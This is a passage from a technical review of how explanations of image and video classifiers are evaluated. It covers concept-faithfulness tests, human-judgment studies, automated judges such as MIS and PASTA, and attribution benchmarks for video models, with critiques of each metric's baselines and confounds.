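| ConceptSHAP's trained network | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| ICE's rebuilt activations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| SURF's weighted sum | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The trained network gives its best score to the random explanation. Random directions can preserve much of the information in the activations, and a million parameters are apparently enough to extract it. The network also gives the perfect explanation a poor score, which is harder to understand and may mean that its training failed. SURF passes, though the test favours it somewhat because the perfect explanation has exactly the form that SURF assumes.

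Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven existing methods on the same classifier, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.20 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.38 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.43 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.63 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.88 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.88 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.93 | 0.2% |

Five methods recover the network's top class at least 90% of the time, but their probability errors range from 0.20 to 0.88. A benchmark that reported only top-class agreement would have ranked HU-MCD first and hidden most of these differences. Part of the good agreement also comes from a remainder that ICE, MCD and HU-MCD include for whatever their concepts don't capture. Users never see this remainder, which nobody can show as a readable concept.

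The SAE was not the best on every task. For a network that predicts face attributes, rebuilding the output from MCD's concepts gave 96.6% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for the SAE. As the number of concepts grew, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, while several other methods barely improved or got worse.

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful, which is a little harsh on some of them. Most of the methods find each class's concepts using only pictures of that class, but SURF then applies those concepts to pictures of every other class. A method may correctly explain why the network classified a photograph as a goldfinch even if its "pelican" concepts give nonsense on goldfinches. Still, the network chose "goldfinch" because it scored higher than the alternatives, so an explanation that gets the alternatives wrong is incomplete. Reporting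 the error for the predicted class separately would show whether a method fails on that class or only on the alternatives.

SURF applies only to the last layer, where the network has only a weighted sum left to compute. Concepts from earlier layers pass through further non-linear steps, so even a perfect description of them would fail this test. For those layers, a benchmark could allow a small trained surrogate of fixed size, but it should also report how well that surrogate does with random concepts.

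## People as judges, and automated substitutes

SURF tests whether an explanation contains enough to recalculate the network's output, without requiring a person to read it. A human study can test whether readers learn anything from an explanation if it asks them to predict something checkable, such as which class the model chose or which picture activates a unit. Asking whether an explanation seems clear or convincing doesn't test this, because people often like explanations that don't help them.

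### Choosing between predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree in 19 studies with 50 participants each. Like ProtoPNet, ProtoTree matches parts of a picture to prototypes, but it arranges the matches as a series of yes-or-no decisions. The main studies used bird photographs from CUB and hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations rather than their knowledge of birds.

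The studies used three tasks:

- Agreement shows one prediction with its explanation and asks whether the prediction is correct.
- Distinction shows explanations for four possible classes and asks which class is correct. Guessing gives 25%.
- Output prediction shows the same four explanations and asks which class the model chose. Guessing again gives 25%.

| Result on CUB | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
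|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the model when it was right | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed the model when it was wrong | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the correct class, model right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the correct class, model wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |
| Picked the model's choice, model right | 69.2% | 50.4% | – | – |
| Picked the model's choice, model wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | – | – |

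Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method, which Kim and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. The ranking of methods depends on the task. Grad-CAM was best at helping people pick the correct class when the model was right. But when people saw only one explanation, Grad-CAM barely helped them notice errors. Their belief in the model was only 5 points lower when it was wrong than when it was right, compared with 20 points lower for ProtoPNet.

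The 26.4% for Grad-CAM is not evidence of unfaithful maps, because when a model is wrong, a faithful explanation should show more support for the wrong class than for the right one. Output prediction is the better benchmark task because the correct answer is the model's own output. On that task, people using Grad-CAM identified the model's wrong choice about twice as often as they would have by guessing.

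BagNet picks the class whose heatmap has the highest total, so participants only had to find the most strongly coloured map. They found it half the time when BagNet was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. BagNet ranked first in both FunnyBirds and the single-patch removal test, so an explanation can be close to the network's computation and still be hard for people to use.

Prototype explanations rely on the reader seeing why the model treats two patches as similar, but people's similarity ratings did not reliably correlate with those of ProtoPNet or ProtoTree. For ProtoTree, the correlation was only 0.06. Comparisons between the four methods are less certain, because each had its own interface. For example, ProtoTree can take up to ten decisions, but Kim and colleagues asked participants to make only the last two. A shared benchmark would have to standardize how much of each explanation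 people see.

Participants valued the explanations anyway. On average, to use a model without explanations, they wanted it to be 6.2 points more accurate than one with explanations for low-risk tasks, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. Overlap scores can't replace these studies, since Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a Grad-CAM map covered the object and how confident people were in the prediction. The studies are also not very expensive, as one of the Grad-CAM studies cost $70.

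### Guessing which picture activates a unit

HIVE tests explanations of single predictions, while *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) tests explanations of single units. In its forced-choice task, participants see examples that strongly activate a unit, then pick which of two new pictures they think activates it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

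Borowski and colleagues compared ordinary photographs with synthetic images optimised to activate a unit as much as possible. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, and they were more accurate, faster and more confident with photographs. Any method that generates pictures to explain a unit should therefore have to beat a plain set of photographs.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same task to compare nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network from almost a decade earlier, to versions of CLIP trained on 400 million images. The study covered 767 units, with about 30 participants per unit. Each participant saw nine examples that activated the unit most and nine that activated it least.

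With photographs as examples, every model scored about 80%. The newer architectures, a vision transformer and a convolutional network called ConvNeXt, scored slightly below GoogLeNet. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% but was unrelated to these scores. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that making models larger and more capable does not make their units easier to understand.

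The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new pictures came from the extreme ends of each unit's range. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the study with slightly less extreme pictures, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Scores fell sharply, and almost to chance with synthetic examples. A benchmark should therefore take test pictures from the whole range.

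### How people beat chance without useful examples

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another way the forced choice inflates scores. Suppose the pictures that least activate a unit all show corn, and so does one of the two new pictures. A participant can then pick the other picture without knowing what the unit responds to.

To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the most activating examples with pictures ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000 by how strongly they activated the unit. These pictures should reveal almost nothing about the unit, so participants should have scored about 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

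The two baselines differ, so the published scores of 83% and 80% aren't directly comparable. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's baseline, which reverses the ranking. But a model with a 60% baseline has less room to improve than one with a 53.6% baseline. The rescaling that suits the SAE collages also works here, because it divides each gain by the largest gain possible. It gives ResNet-50 a corrected score of $(0.83 - 0.60)/(1 - 0.60) = 0.575$.

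| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 83% | 80% |
| Baseline with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Score minus baseline | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Corrected score | 57.5% | 56.9% |

The models are practically tied under this second correction. The reversal is also statistically uncertain, because ViT-B/32 leads by 3.4 points after subtraction and sampling error in the two baselines alone gives a margin of about 3 points. It is safer to conclude that a raw difference of 3 points on this task doesn't show which model is easier to understand.

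It is also debatable whether a benchmark should remove the whole baseline. The fact that a unit does not respond to corn is real but limited information about it. A benchmark could report scores with and without the positive examples, so readers can see how much those examples added.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. In the localizability task, participants click where they think a feature is active in a new picture. In the semanticity task, they write a short description of what the feature represents.

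They tested six vision transformers. Two were supervised models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B. The other four were foundation models, which learn from large collections of pictures and serve many purposes: DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and CLIP and SigLIP, which both learn from captioned pictures. They trained an SAE on each model's last layer and used the SAE's latents as the features.

To choose comparable latents, Colin and colleagues took 559 photographs from different ImageNet classes and found the three latents that mattered most to each model's prediction on each photograph. Participants then saw nine pictures that activate a latent, heatmaps of where it was active in them, and a synthetic image. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed their checks.

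The answer key for the clicks is a RISE heatmap of the latent's activation in the new picture. If $p$ is the share of pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ is the same share for the heatmap's mean value, the score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2mm] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose 70% of the pixels are below the mean, as happens when a feature is active in one small area. A click at the 85th percentile scores $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.15/0.30 = 0.75$, and a click at the 35th percentile scores 0.25. A click on a pixel with exactly the mean value scores 0.5.

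Random clicks average 0.40 on this map, not the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues describe as chance level. The 70% of clicks that fall below the mean average 0.25, and the other 30% average 0.75. In general, random clicks average $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, where $p_\mu$ is the share that fall below the mean. Chance is therefore lower for features that are active in a small area, and a benchmark should subtract the random score for each map. This flaw probably doesn't explain the main result, because it lowers the scores of the models with the most localised features, which included the supervised models.

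To assess semanticity, Colin and colleagues use CLIP to compare each description with small crops around the most active spot in the nine example pictures. They call the average similarity "plausibility", and its chance level is 0.19. They also measure how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature match, and ask participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
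|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability (out of 100) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement between descriptions | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, although these had the lowest localizability and agreement. If researchers had only asked people how well they understood the features, DINOv2 would have ranked first.

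Six models are too few to support Colin and colleagues' further conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to performance. For example, the correlation between ImageNet classification performance and localizability was −0.48. That is not statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

Localizability correlated at 0.91 with how concentrated a feature's activation was. That seems plausible, since a compact area is easier to point to than a diffuse one. But some of the correlation could come from RISE, because Colin and colleagues computed both measures from its heatmaps. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost 9 points higher than DINOv2.

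### Checking the SAE and the answer key

These scores describe each model together with its SAE. If the SAE for DINOv2 separated its features badly, DINOv2 would look hard to understand even if better features were available. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE on each model from a different random start and counted a latent as stable if the second SAE had a similar one. The share of stable latents ranged from 50% for CLIP to 84% for DINOv2. Using only stable latents changed localizability by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models still scored better than all four foundation models.

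That rules out unstable latents as the explanation, but all six SAEs had the same design and were trained on ImageNet. The features also came from an ImageNet classification task, which may favour models trained on class labels. Repeating the study with another type of SAE and images from another source would test whether the SAE design or the dataset affected the result.

The choice of RISE matters more. Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks again with HSIC, another method that hides parts of the picture:

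| Answer key | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| HSIC | 69.2 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 57.8 |

They say that the broad order stays the same after the change of answer key, and ViT-B does stay first, with DINOv2 and SigLIP still in the bottom two places. But ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S falls below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.71, which is not significant with six models. The new ranking still supports the claim that ViT-B's features are easier to locate than DINOv2's, but not the claim that supervised models in general beat foundation models.

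Participants also saw RISE heatmaps on the example pictures, so they may have learned where RISE tends to highlight. This could be one reason scores fell for every model under HSIC. Covering the clicked area with a realistic fill and measuring how much the latent's activation falls would give a more independent answer key, though this method has the usual problems of removal tests.

The clicking task also needs a control like the one that revealed the flaw in the forced-choice task. The latents matter to the model's prediction, so many are probably active on the main object. Someone who always clicks on the main object might therefore score well without understanding any of the latents. Showing participants the examples for a different latent would measure this directly, but Colin and colleagues don't report such a test.

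Using CLIP to score descriptions seems less of a problem. Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other models, and ViT-B beat all four foundation models every time. SigLIP came last even when it was the scorer. Plausibility still can't distinguish a precise description from one that is too broad, because it uses only pictures that activate the feature. For example, "bird" and "yellow wing" may both fit nine crops of goldfinch wings.

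### An image-similarity model in place of people

Zimmermann's group paid participants about $12,000 to compare nine models. To test many more, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants in the forced choice with DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgments of how similar two pictures are. They describe the resulting measure, the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

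Let $E^+$ be the examples that activate a unit strongly and $E^-$ those that activate it weakly. For a new picture $q$, $s(q, E)$ is its average similarity to a set of examples, and

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

measures how much better it matches the strong examples. If $q^+$ is the new picture that activates the unit more and $q^-$ the one that activates it less, the probability of a correct choice is

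$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. The constant $\alpha$ sets how confident the choices are, and it is the only number fitted to human data. A unit's MIS is its average $p$ over 20 pairs of new pictures.

The scores closely match people's results on this task. The correlation with human scores was 0.98 across the models from the 2023 study and 0.80 across single units, where noise in the human scores would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested 236 new participants on the units with the highest and lowest MIS in two networks. As predicted, people found the high-scoring units easy and the low-scoring ones hard, with a correlation of 0.85.

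They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, and estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. GoogLeNet ranked first. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. If the MIS does measure interpretability, this is stronger evidence about how interpretability relates to capability than either human study provides.

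However, the shortcut people use can also inflate the MIS. If $q^-$ and all the weak examples show corn, $\Delta(q^-)$ is strongly negative, which makes $p$ high even when the strong examples have nothing in common. A correlation of 0.98 with human scores doesn't rule this out, because the shortcut inflates those scores too. Running Colin and colleagues' control through the MIS would give every unit its own baseline with little extra work.

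An untrained ResNet-50 also scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. During training, its score peaked at about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that simple features such as colours come first and harder ones later replace them. If so, a developer who optimised the MIS might get a network made up largely of colour detectors.

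DreamSim could also miss concepts shared by pictures that look different, such as "facing left". MS, the monosemanticity score for SAE latents, similarly depends on an image encoder. When Zimmermann and colleagues used the MIS to compare two kinds of SAE with a model's original units, they found no systematic difference. They call this analysis exploratory, and it doesn't settle whether the SAEs failed to help or the MIS failed to detect an improvement.

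### Predicting which explanations people prefer

The MIS compares units but can't compare a heatmap with a list of concepts. PASTA, introduced in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026), can do this because it predicts the ratings people give to both kinds of explanation. To build it, the researchers collected 633,000 ratings from 24 annotators, covering 20 interpretability methods, seven underlying models and 1,000 images.

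Annotators rated whether an explanation matched how they would explain the class themselves, whether they could trust it, and whether they and other people could understand it. They also answered two questions about how much the explanation changed when the picture did. They generally preferred heatmaps to concept bottleneck explanations.

The PASTA-score converts each explanation into a form that a vision-language model can process, such as by overlaying a heatmap on the picture or turning a list of concepts into a sentence. A small network then predicts the rating from the model's vector and the class label. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the score on pictures and methods that were not in its training data.

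| Question | Best correlation of PASTA-score with people | One annotator with the most common rating |
|---|---|---|
| Matches how I would explain the class | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Can be trusted | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Easy to understand | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Understandable to most people | 0.25 | 0.74 |

The comparison in the last column slightly favors people, since each annotator's own rating helps determine the most common rating. Even so, 0.50 is too low to justify replacing people in judging single explanations, and 0.25 is worse. Averages over many pictures may be more reliable, but a benchmark's designers would need to check this before using them to rank methods.

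PASTA wouldn't test faithfulness even if its predictions improved, because neither the annotators' main question nor the scoring network measures what the classifier uses. For example, if a Waterbirds classifier relies on the background, people would probably rate a correct map that highlights the water below an incorrect one that highlights the bird.

Kazmierczak and colleagues modified RISE to favour heatmaps with a high PASTA-score. In one example, using only the PASTA-score raised the predicted rating from 4.13 to 4.32 but cut the faithfulness measure from 0.098 to 0.033, and the map highlighted areas that the original did not. In a second example, faithfulness hardly changed. They warn that maps made only to please people may not describe the model.

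In another experiment, Kazmierczak and colleagues used the PASTA-score to choose one of 13 explanation methods for each picture. The chosen maps had an average faithfulness of 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all the methods. They take this as evidence that explanations can become more appealing without becoming less faithful. But both values are close to zero, so there was little faithfulness to lose.

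### Language models as judges of unit labels

People can also check labels such as "yellow plumage". Usually, as in Network Dissection, they look at the pictures that activate a unit most and say whether the label fits. Like judging plausibility, this can't show when a label is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found that scores based only on highly activating inputs fail simple sanity checks.

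*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how well a label describes a unit across all inputs. It also combines several people's ratings using a statistical model of their errors, which cuts the number of ratings needed to about a fifth.

Language models are cheaper judges still, and most tests of them in this role use units from text models. In *RouterInterp* (2026), two people and a language model judged the same 150 pieces of text. The model agreed with the people about as often as the two people agreed with each other. This supports using it as a substitute, though the sample is small.

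*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that a judge can score well on the test items without reading the label. The judge receives a label and a short piece of text with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In the positive items, the text is a 17-token window centred on the token that most activates the SAE latent. A rule that only checks whether the middle token is marked got 97.9% balanced accuracy, which gives positive and negative items equal weight, while the language models that read the label got 83.8%.

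The judges did not seem to be using this shortcut, since they rarely followed the middle token in the few items where it pointed to the wrong answer. But a judge could get a nearly perfect score without reading any labels, so a high score is not evidence that the labels are good.

A vision benchmark could easily have the same fault. If every positive item is a crop centred on the most active spot and the negative items are random crops, a judge can look for a centred object and ignore the label. Choosing both kinds of crop the same way would remove this clue. The benchmark should also give the judge labels from other units, since a valid score should fall to chance when the labels are wrong.

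Even with fair items, scores depend on how researchers produce the labels. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the language model that writes the labels, limited labels to ten words, and paraphrased them. It attributes most of the variation in scores to pipeline choices like these. A leaderboard for unit labels would therefore have to standardize the judge, its instructions and the label length, and score several paraphrases of each label to show how much wording affects the score.

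## Where and when a video explanation points

Unlike an attribution map for a photograph, one for a video has to show when the evidence appears as well as where. If a network splits each of 16 frames into 196 patches, the map has 3,136 cells to score. In a clip of a hand pushing a cup off a table, a map that highlights the cup in every frame may mark the right place, but it doesn't show whether the classifier needed the frames where the cup tips over the edge.

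Some methods score place and time separately. Wang and Liu (2024) adapted SHAP to score eight segments of a video and LIME to score regions of single frames. Exact SHAP runs the model on every combination of segments, so even eight segments take $2^8 = 256$ runs. Their version of LIME uses an image classifier that sees one frame at a time, so its maps describe that classifier rather than the video model. Their own method, STAA, computes both kinds of score from a video transformer's attention weights in a single run.

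### Removing part of a video

Deletion and insertion tests are harder to interpret on video because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If a test deletes the frame where a cup tips, the next frame still shows almost the same thing, so the classifier's output barely changes and the deleted frame looks unimportant. The same thing happens in images when a test deletes a bird's beak but the tail is enough to identify the species.

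Deleting a frame also disrupts the motion around it. Replacing it with a grey frame adds a flash, closing the gap makes moving objects jump, and repeating the previous frame makes them stop and then jump. A classifier that relies on motion may react to any of these changes even if it didn't need the missing frame.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, found that the insertion and deletion tests ranked the same methods differently. In one comparison, random maps beat Grad-CAM on deletion. The researchers suspect that small scattered gaps confuse a network even when a person can still easily recognise the clip.

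To choose between the tests, they proposed a reliability score based on two assumptions: a reasonable method should beat a random map on each clip, and the ranking of methods should be similar across clips. Let $\rho_{pq}$ be the rank correlation between the methods' scores on clips $p$ and $q$, and let $w_p$ be the share of methods that beat a random map on clip $p$. The reliability is

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{p<q} w_p w_q\,\rho_{pq}}{\sum_{p<q} w_p w_q}$$

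Suppose every method beats the random map on clips 1 and 2, but only a fifth of them do on clip 3. If the rankings on clips 1 and 2 correlate at 0.9 and those for each pair that includes clip 3 correlate at 0.1, then $\alpha = (0.9 + 0.02 + 0.02)/(1 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.67$. Without the weights, $\alpha$ would be 0.37, because clip 3 would count as much as the other clips.

Insertion was much more reliable than deletion by this measure, so Li and colleagues used insertion for their main comparison. But the weights affect $\alpha$ only when they differ between clips. If a fifth of the methods beat the random map on each clip, the weights cancel and $\alpha$ is the same as if all of them did. A benchmark should therefore report the average $w_p$ separately. A test can also get a high $\alpha$ by being consistently wrong, since one that always gives smooth maps higher scores may rank the methods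 the same way on every clip.

Insertion may have this fault. Li and colleagues tested R(2+1)D, a convolutional network for video, on 25 classes from Something-Something v2. Grad-CAM had the highest insertion score, 0.54, compared with 0.39 for their own method, STEP, and 0.11 for random maps. Yet Grad-CAM's maps had only two time steps for 16 frames, on a dataset meant to require motion. Li and colleagues suggest that the network depends on large continuous regions. Alternatively, inserting a compact block may help any classifier more than inserting scattered patches. A random block spanning several frames would be a good control, like the random rectangles for photographs.

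### Six removal methods and five scores

*REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024) adapted six removal-based methods to video and tested them on three networks, with 30 videos from each of three datasets. Three of the methods are LIME, SHAP and RISE. The other three are SOS, which hides one block at a time; LOCO, which hides one irregular region at a time; and UP, which hides everything except one region. All six blur the parts they hide.

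The table shows the results for TPN, a convolutional network for video. Average drop is how much confidence the network loses when the video is blurred most where the map is lowest. Pointing is the share of videos that pass the Pointing Game, using a box around the person performing the action. Only the last two columns use boxes, which were available for one dataset.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Average drop (lower is better) | Pointing | Average IoU |
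|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.76 | 32% | 33% | 18% |
| SHAP | 0.18 | 0.69 | 38% | 30% | 16% |
| RISE | 0.18 | 0.67 | 6% | 33% | 16% |
| LOCO | 0.24 | 0.66 | 76% | 37% | 16% |
| SOS | 0.26 | 0.57 | 40% | 53% | 12% |
| UP | 0.40 | 0.46 | 81% | 23% | 17% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.20 | 0.69 | 24% | 10% | 15% |

LIME is best on deletion and insertion, RISE on average drop, and SOS on pointing, though SOS has the worst IoU. Several things could explain this:

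- Average drop favours maps that are high almost everywhere, because they leave most of the video unblurred. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suspect that RISE won because less of the video was perturbed.
- Pointing checks only the map's highest point, while IoU compares whole regions. If a map marks only a person's face, it passes the pointing test but gets a low IoU with a box around the whole body.
- Deletion and insertion used the same blur as the six removal methods, which may give those methods an advantage over Grad-CAM.
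- The box scores come from only 30 videos. SOS's lead over LOCO on pointing is 16 videos to 11, and sampling error alone is about 9 percentage points for each.

Gaya-Morey and colleagues also argue that localisation depends mainly on the network and is therefore better for comparing networks than for comparing methods. But comparing networks again assumes that the method is equally accurate on all of them, and the pointing results give little reason to expect that. LOCO scored 27% on one network and 43% on another, while SOS scored 40% on the first and 27% on the second.

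### A score that rewards marking everything

In *Gradient Frequency Modulation for Visually Explaining Video Understanding Models*, Lin, Bao and colleagues (2021) wanted to measure whether a map follows an object through a video. Their spatiotemporal consistency score counts the pixels inside the object's boxes where the map exceeds a threshold. The published formula gives a raw count, but they report percentages, so they presumably divide by the number of pixels in the boxes.

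The score ignores everything outside the boxes. Consider a clip of 16 frames with 100 cells each, in which the box covers 20 cells per frame, or 320 of 1,600 in total:

| Map | Cells marked inside the boxes | Cells marked outside | Consistency | IoU | Share of marked cells inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 320 | 1,280 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Most of the object | 240 | 60 | 75% | 0.63 | 0.80 |
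| Only the hands | 40 | 0 | 12.5% | 0.125 | 1.00 |

The map that marks everything gets a perfect consistency score, although it contains no information. Its IoU is only $320/1600 = 0.20$, because the 1,280 cells outside the boxes count towards the union. But IoU scores the map of the hands even lower, although the classifier may have used only the hands. The last column handles both cases better, as long as readers know that its chance level here is 0.20.

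The flaw probably affects some of Lin and colleagues' comparisons more than others. Their method and its two closest competitors all limit how much of the video they mark, so none could score highest by marking everything. Plain gradients scored only 0.4% on one network, possibly because few of their pixels exceeded the threshold.

The score also doesn't measure consistency over time. A map gets 50% whether it covers the whole object in half the frames and nothing in the others, or half the object in every frame. Reporting the score for each frame would distinguish the two cases. But steady coverage isn't always correct, because a model may ignore the object in some frames, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

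### Boxes, steps and controls

Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) ran more careful tests in *READ*. Their method explains VideoMamba, a network that reads a video's patches one after another and keeps a running summary, which the classifier uses at the end. READ splits this summary into a contribution from each patch.

To test place, they used 300 clips from Something-Something v2 with boxes around hands and objects in nearly every frame. They scored pointing separately for each frame. Spatiotemporal IoU compares the top 25% of the map's cells with the boxes across the whole clip. Energy is the share of positive attribution inside the boxes, the same idea as mass accuracy on CLEVR-XAI. These are the results for the middle-sized of three networks:

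| Map | Pointing | Spatiotemporal IoU | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Fixed blob in the centre | 0.70 | 0.32 | – |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

The blob in the centre does at least as well as Layer-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) and Integrated Gradients on both of its available scores. It is also close to the best method on IoU. Without this control, all four methods would look successful.

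The IoU values also have a low ceiling. The random map's energy suggests that the boxes fill about half of the frame. If they filled 49% of every clip, a map that marked a quarter of the frame, all of it inside the boxes, would score only $0.25/0.49 = 0.51$. A benchmark should report this ceiling or match the marked area to the size of the boxes.

MambaLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, scores best on pointing, while READ scores best on energy. READ filters out cells where parts of the network disagree, and its maps put half of the attribution in 1.9% of cells, compared with 6.6% for MambaLRP. This concentration may help its energy score, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness. On a combined insertion and deletion score that ranks all cells together, MambaLRP beat READ on every dataset and network size.

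To test whether READ points to the right time in a video, Trędowicz and colleagues used 300 clips from COIN, a collection of instructional videos with labels for when each step starts and ends. READ's highest-scoring frame fell inside the labelled step in 53 to 59% of clips, depending on the size of the network. Chance is about 50% and sampling error is about 3 points, so the lower figure is hardly better than guessing. The share of READ's attribution inside the step is more convincing, because it was about 60% for all three network sizes and chance is again 50%.

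Layer-CAM's peak fell inside the step in only 18% of clips on the middle-sized network, probably because it peaked on the first frame in 72% of clips, often before the step began. VideoMamba also reads each video backwards, so the first frame comes last, just before the classifier uses the summary. Even on clips of pure noise, MambaLRP scored earlier frames higher, with a correlation of −0.72 between score and position on Something-Something v2. READ's correlation was close to zero there, but it still somewhat favored earlier frames on Kinetics-400, a collection of YouTube clips of human actions.

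Trędowicz and colleagues treat the preference for the first frame as a bias in the attribution methods. But the network itself may rely more on what it read last, and a faithful map should then show that reliance, even on noise. On Something-Something v2, MambaLRP had better whole-frame insertion and deletion scores than READ at all three network sizes, despite its preference for early frames. Comparing the effect of removing the first frame with that of removing later ones would help settle whether the preference comes from the methods or the network.

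They also randomised the network's weights. All four methods passed, with correlations of at most 0.06 between the maps from before and after randomisation on the middle-sized network. Another check compares maps for two different classes on the same clip. For MambaLRP, the correlation was 0.70 when the other class was the network's second-ranked class, but −0.09 when it was a random class. The second-ranked class is often a similar action that shares evidence with the first, so a benchmark has to specify which class to compare and shouldn't treat every high correlation as a failure.

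The results also depended on how the test removed patches. Trędowicz and colleagues either replaced patches with an average colour or left them out of the sequence. Weakening one of READ's filters improved its scores for regions when they replaced patches and lowered them when they left patches out. They also compared the classifier's accuracy on only the highest-scoring frames with its accuracy on evenly spaced frames. Evenly spaced frames are a useful control for video because they avoid redundancy without any knowledge of the network. Choosing frames by attribution gave higher accuracy.

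### When the box is not the evidence

Suppose a classifier recognises swimming from the blue water and the lane ropes, much as the Waterbirds classifier relies on the background. A faithful map would highlight the water and ropes instead of the swimmer, so it would fail a pointing test with boxes around people. Maps of real networks show the same problem. Gaya-Morey and colleagues found that several methods highlighted the wicket in a clip of cricket bowling, outside the box around the bowler. Li and colleagues' maps for basketball sometimes marked the backboard instead of the player.

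The two swaps suggested for Waterbirds would work here too. One edit would show the pool without the swimmer, and the other would show the swimmer in front of a different background. If the classifier outputs "swimming" for both, either the pool or the swimmer is enough for the prediction, and a benchmark shouldn't penalise a map for highlighting only one. The edits have to stay consistent from frame to frame, since flicker would add motion that wasn't in the original video.

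A labelled step has the same limitation. COIN's classes are whole tasks, such as opening a champagne bottle. The bottle may be visible long before anyone touches the cork, so a classifier can identify the task without using the labelled step. A map that scores 60% inside the step could therefore be fairly accurate if the network also uses other frames.

### Questions with marked evidence

Question sets for video-language models are another source of labels. *HERBench* (Ben-Ami, Serussi and colleagues, 2025) contains 26,806 multiple-choice questions about 336 videos averaging six and a half minutes. Each question is meant to require at least three pieces of evidence from different moments. For example, one task is to work out the order of four shots from a film trailer, given a description of each. The dataset draws on automatically generated object tracks, human-verified event logs, and "oracle"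 frames that contain the evidence for an answer. People answered 95.7% of questions correctly from the oracle frames and 88.8% from the full video, so the frames seem well chosen.

These labels show what a person needs to answer the question, which may differ from what a model used. A correct answer doesn't confirm an explanation of how the model reached it, because the model may have guessed from only five options or used a frame nobody marked. A model can also answer incorrectly when given all the right frames, as the models in the study often did.

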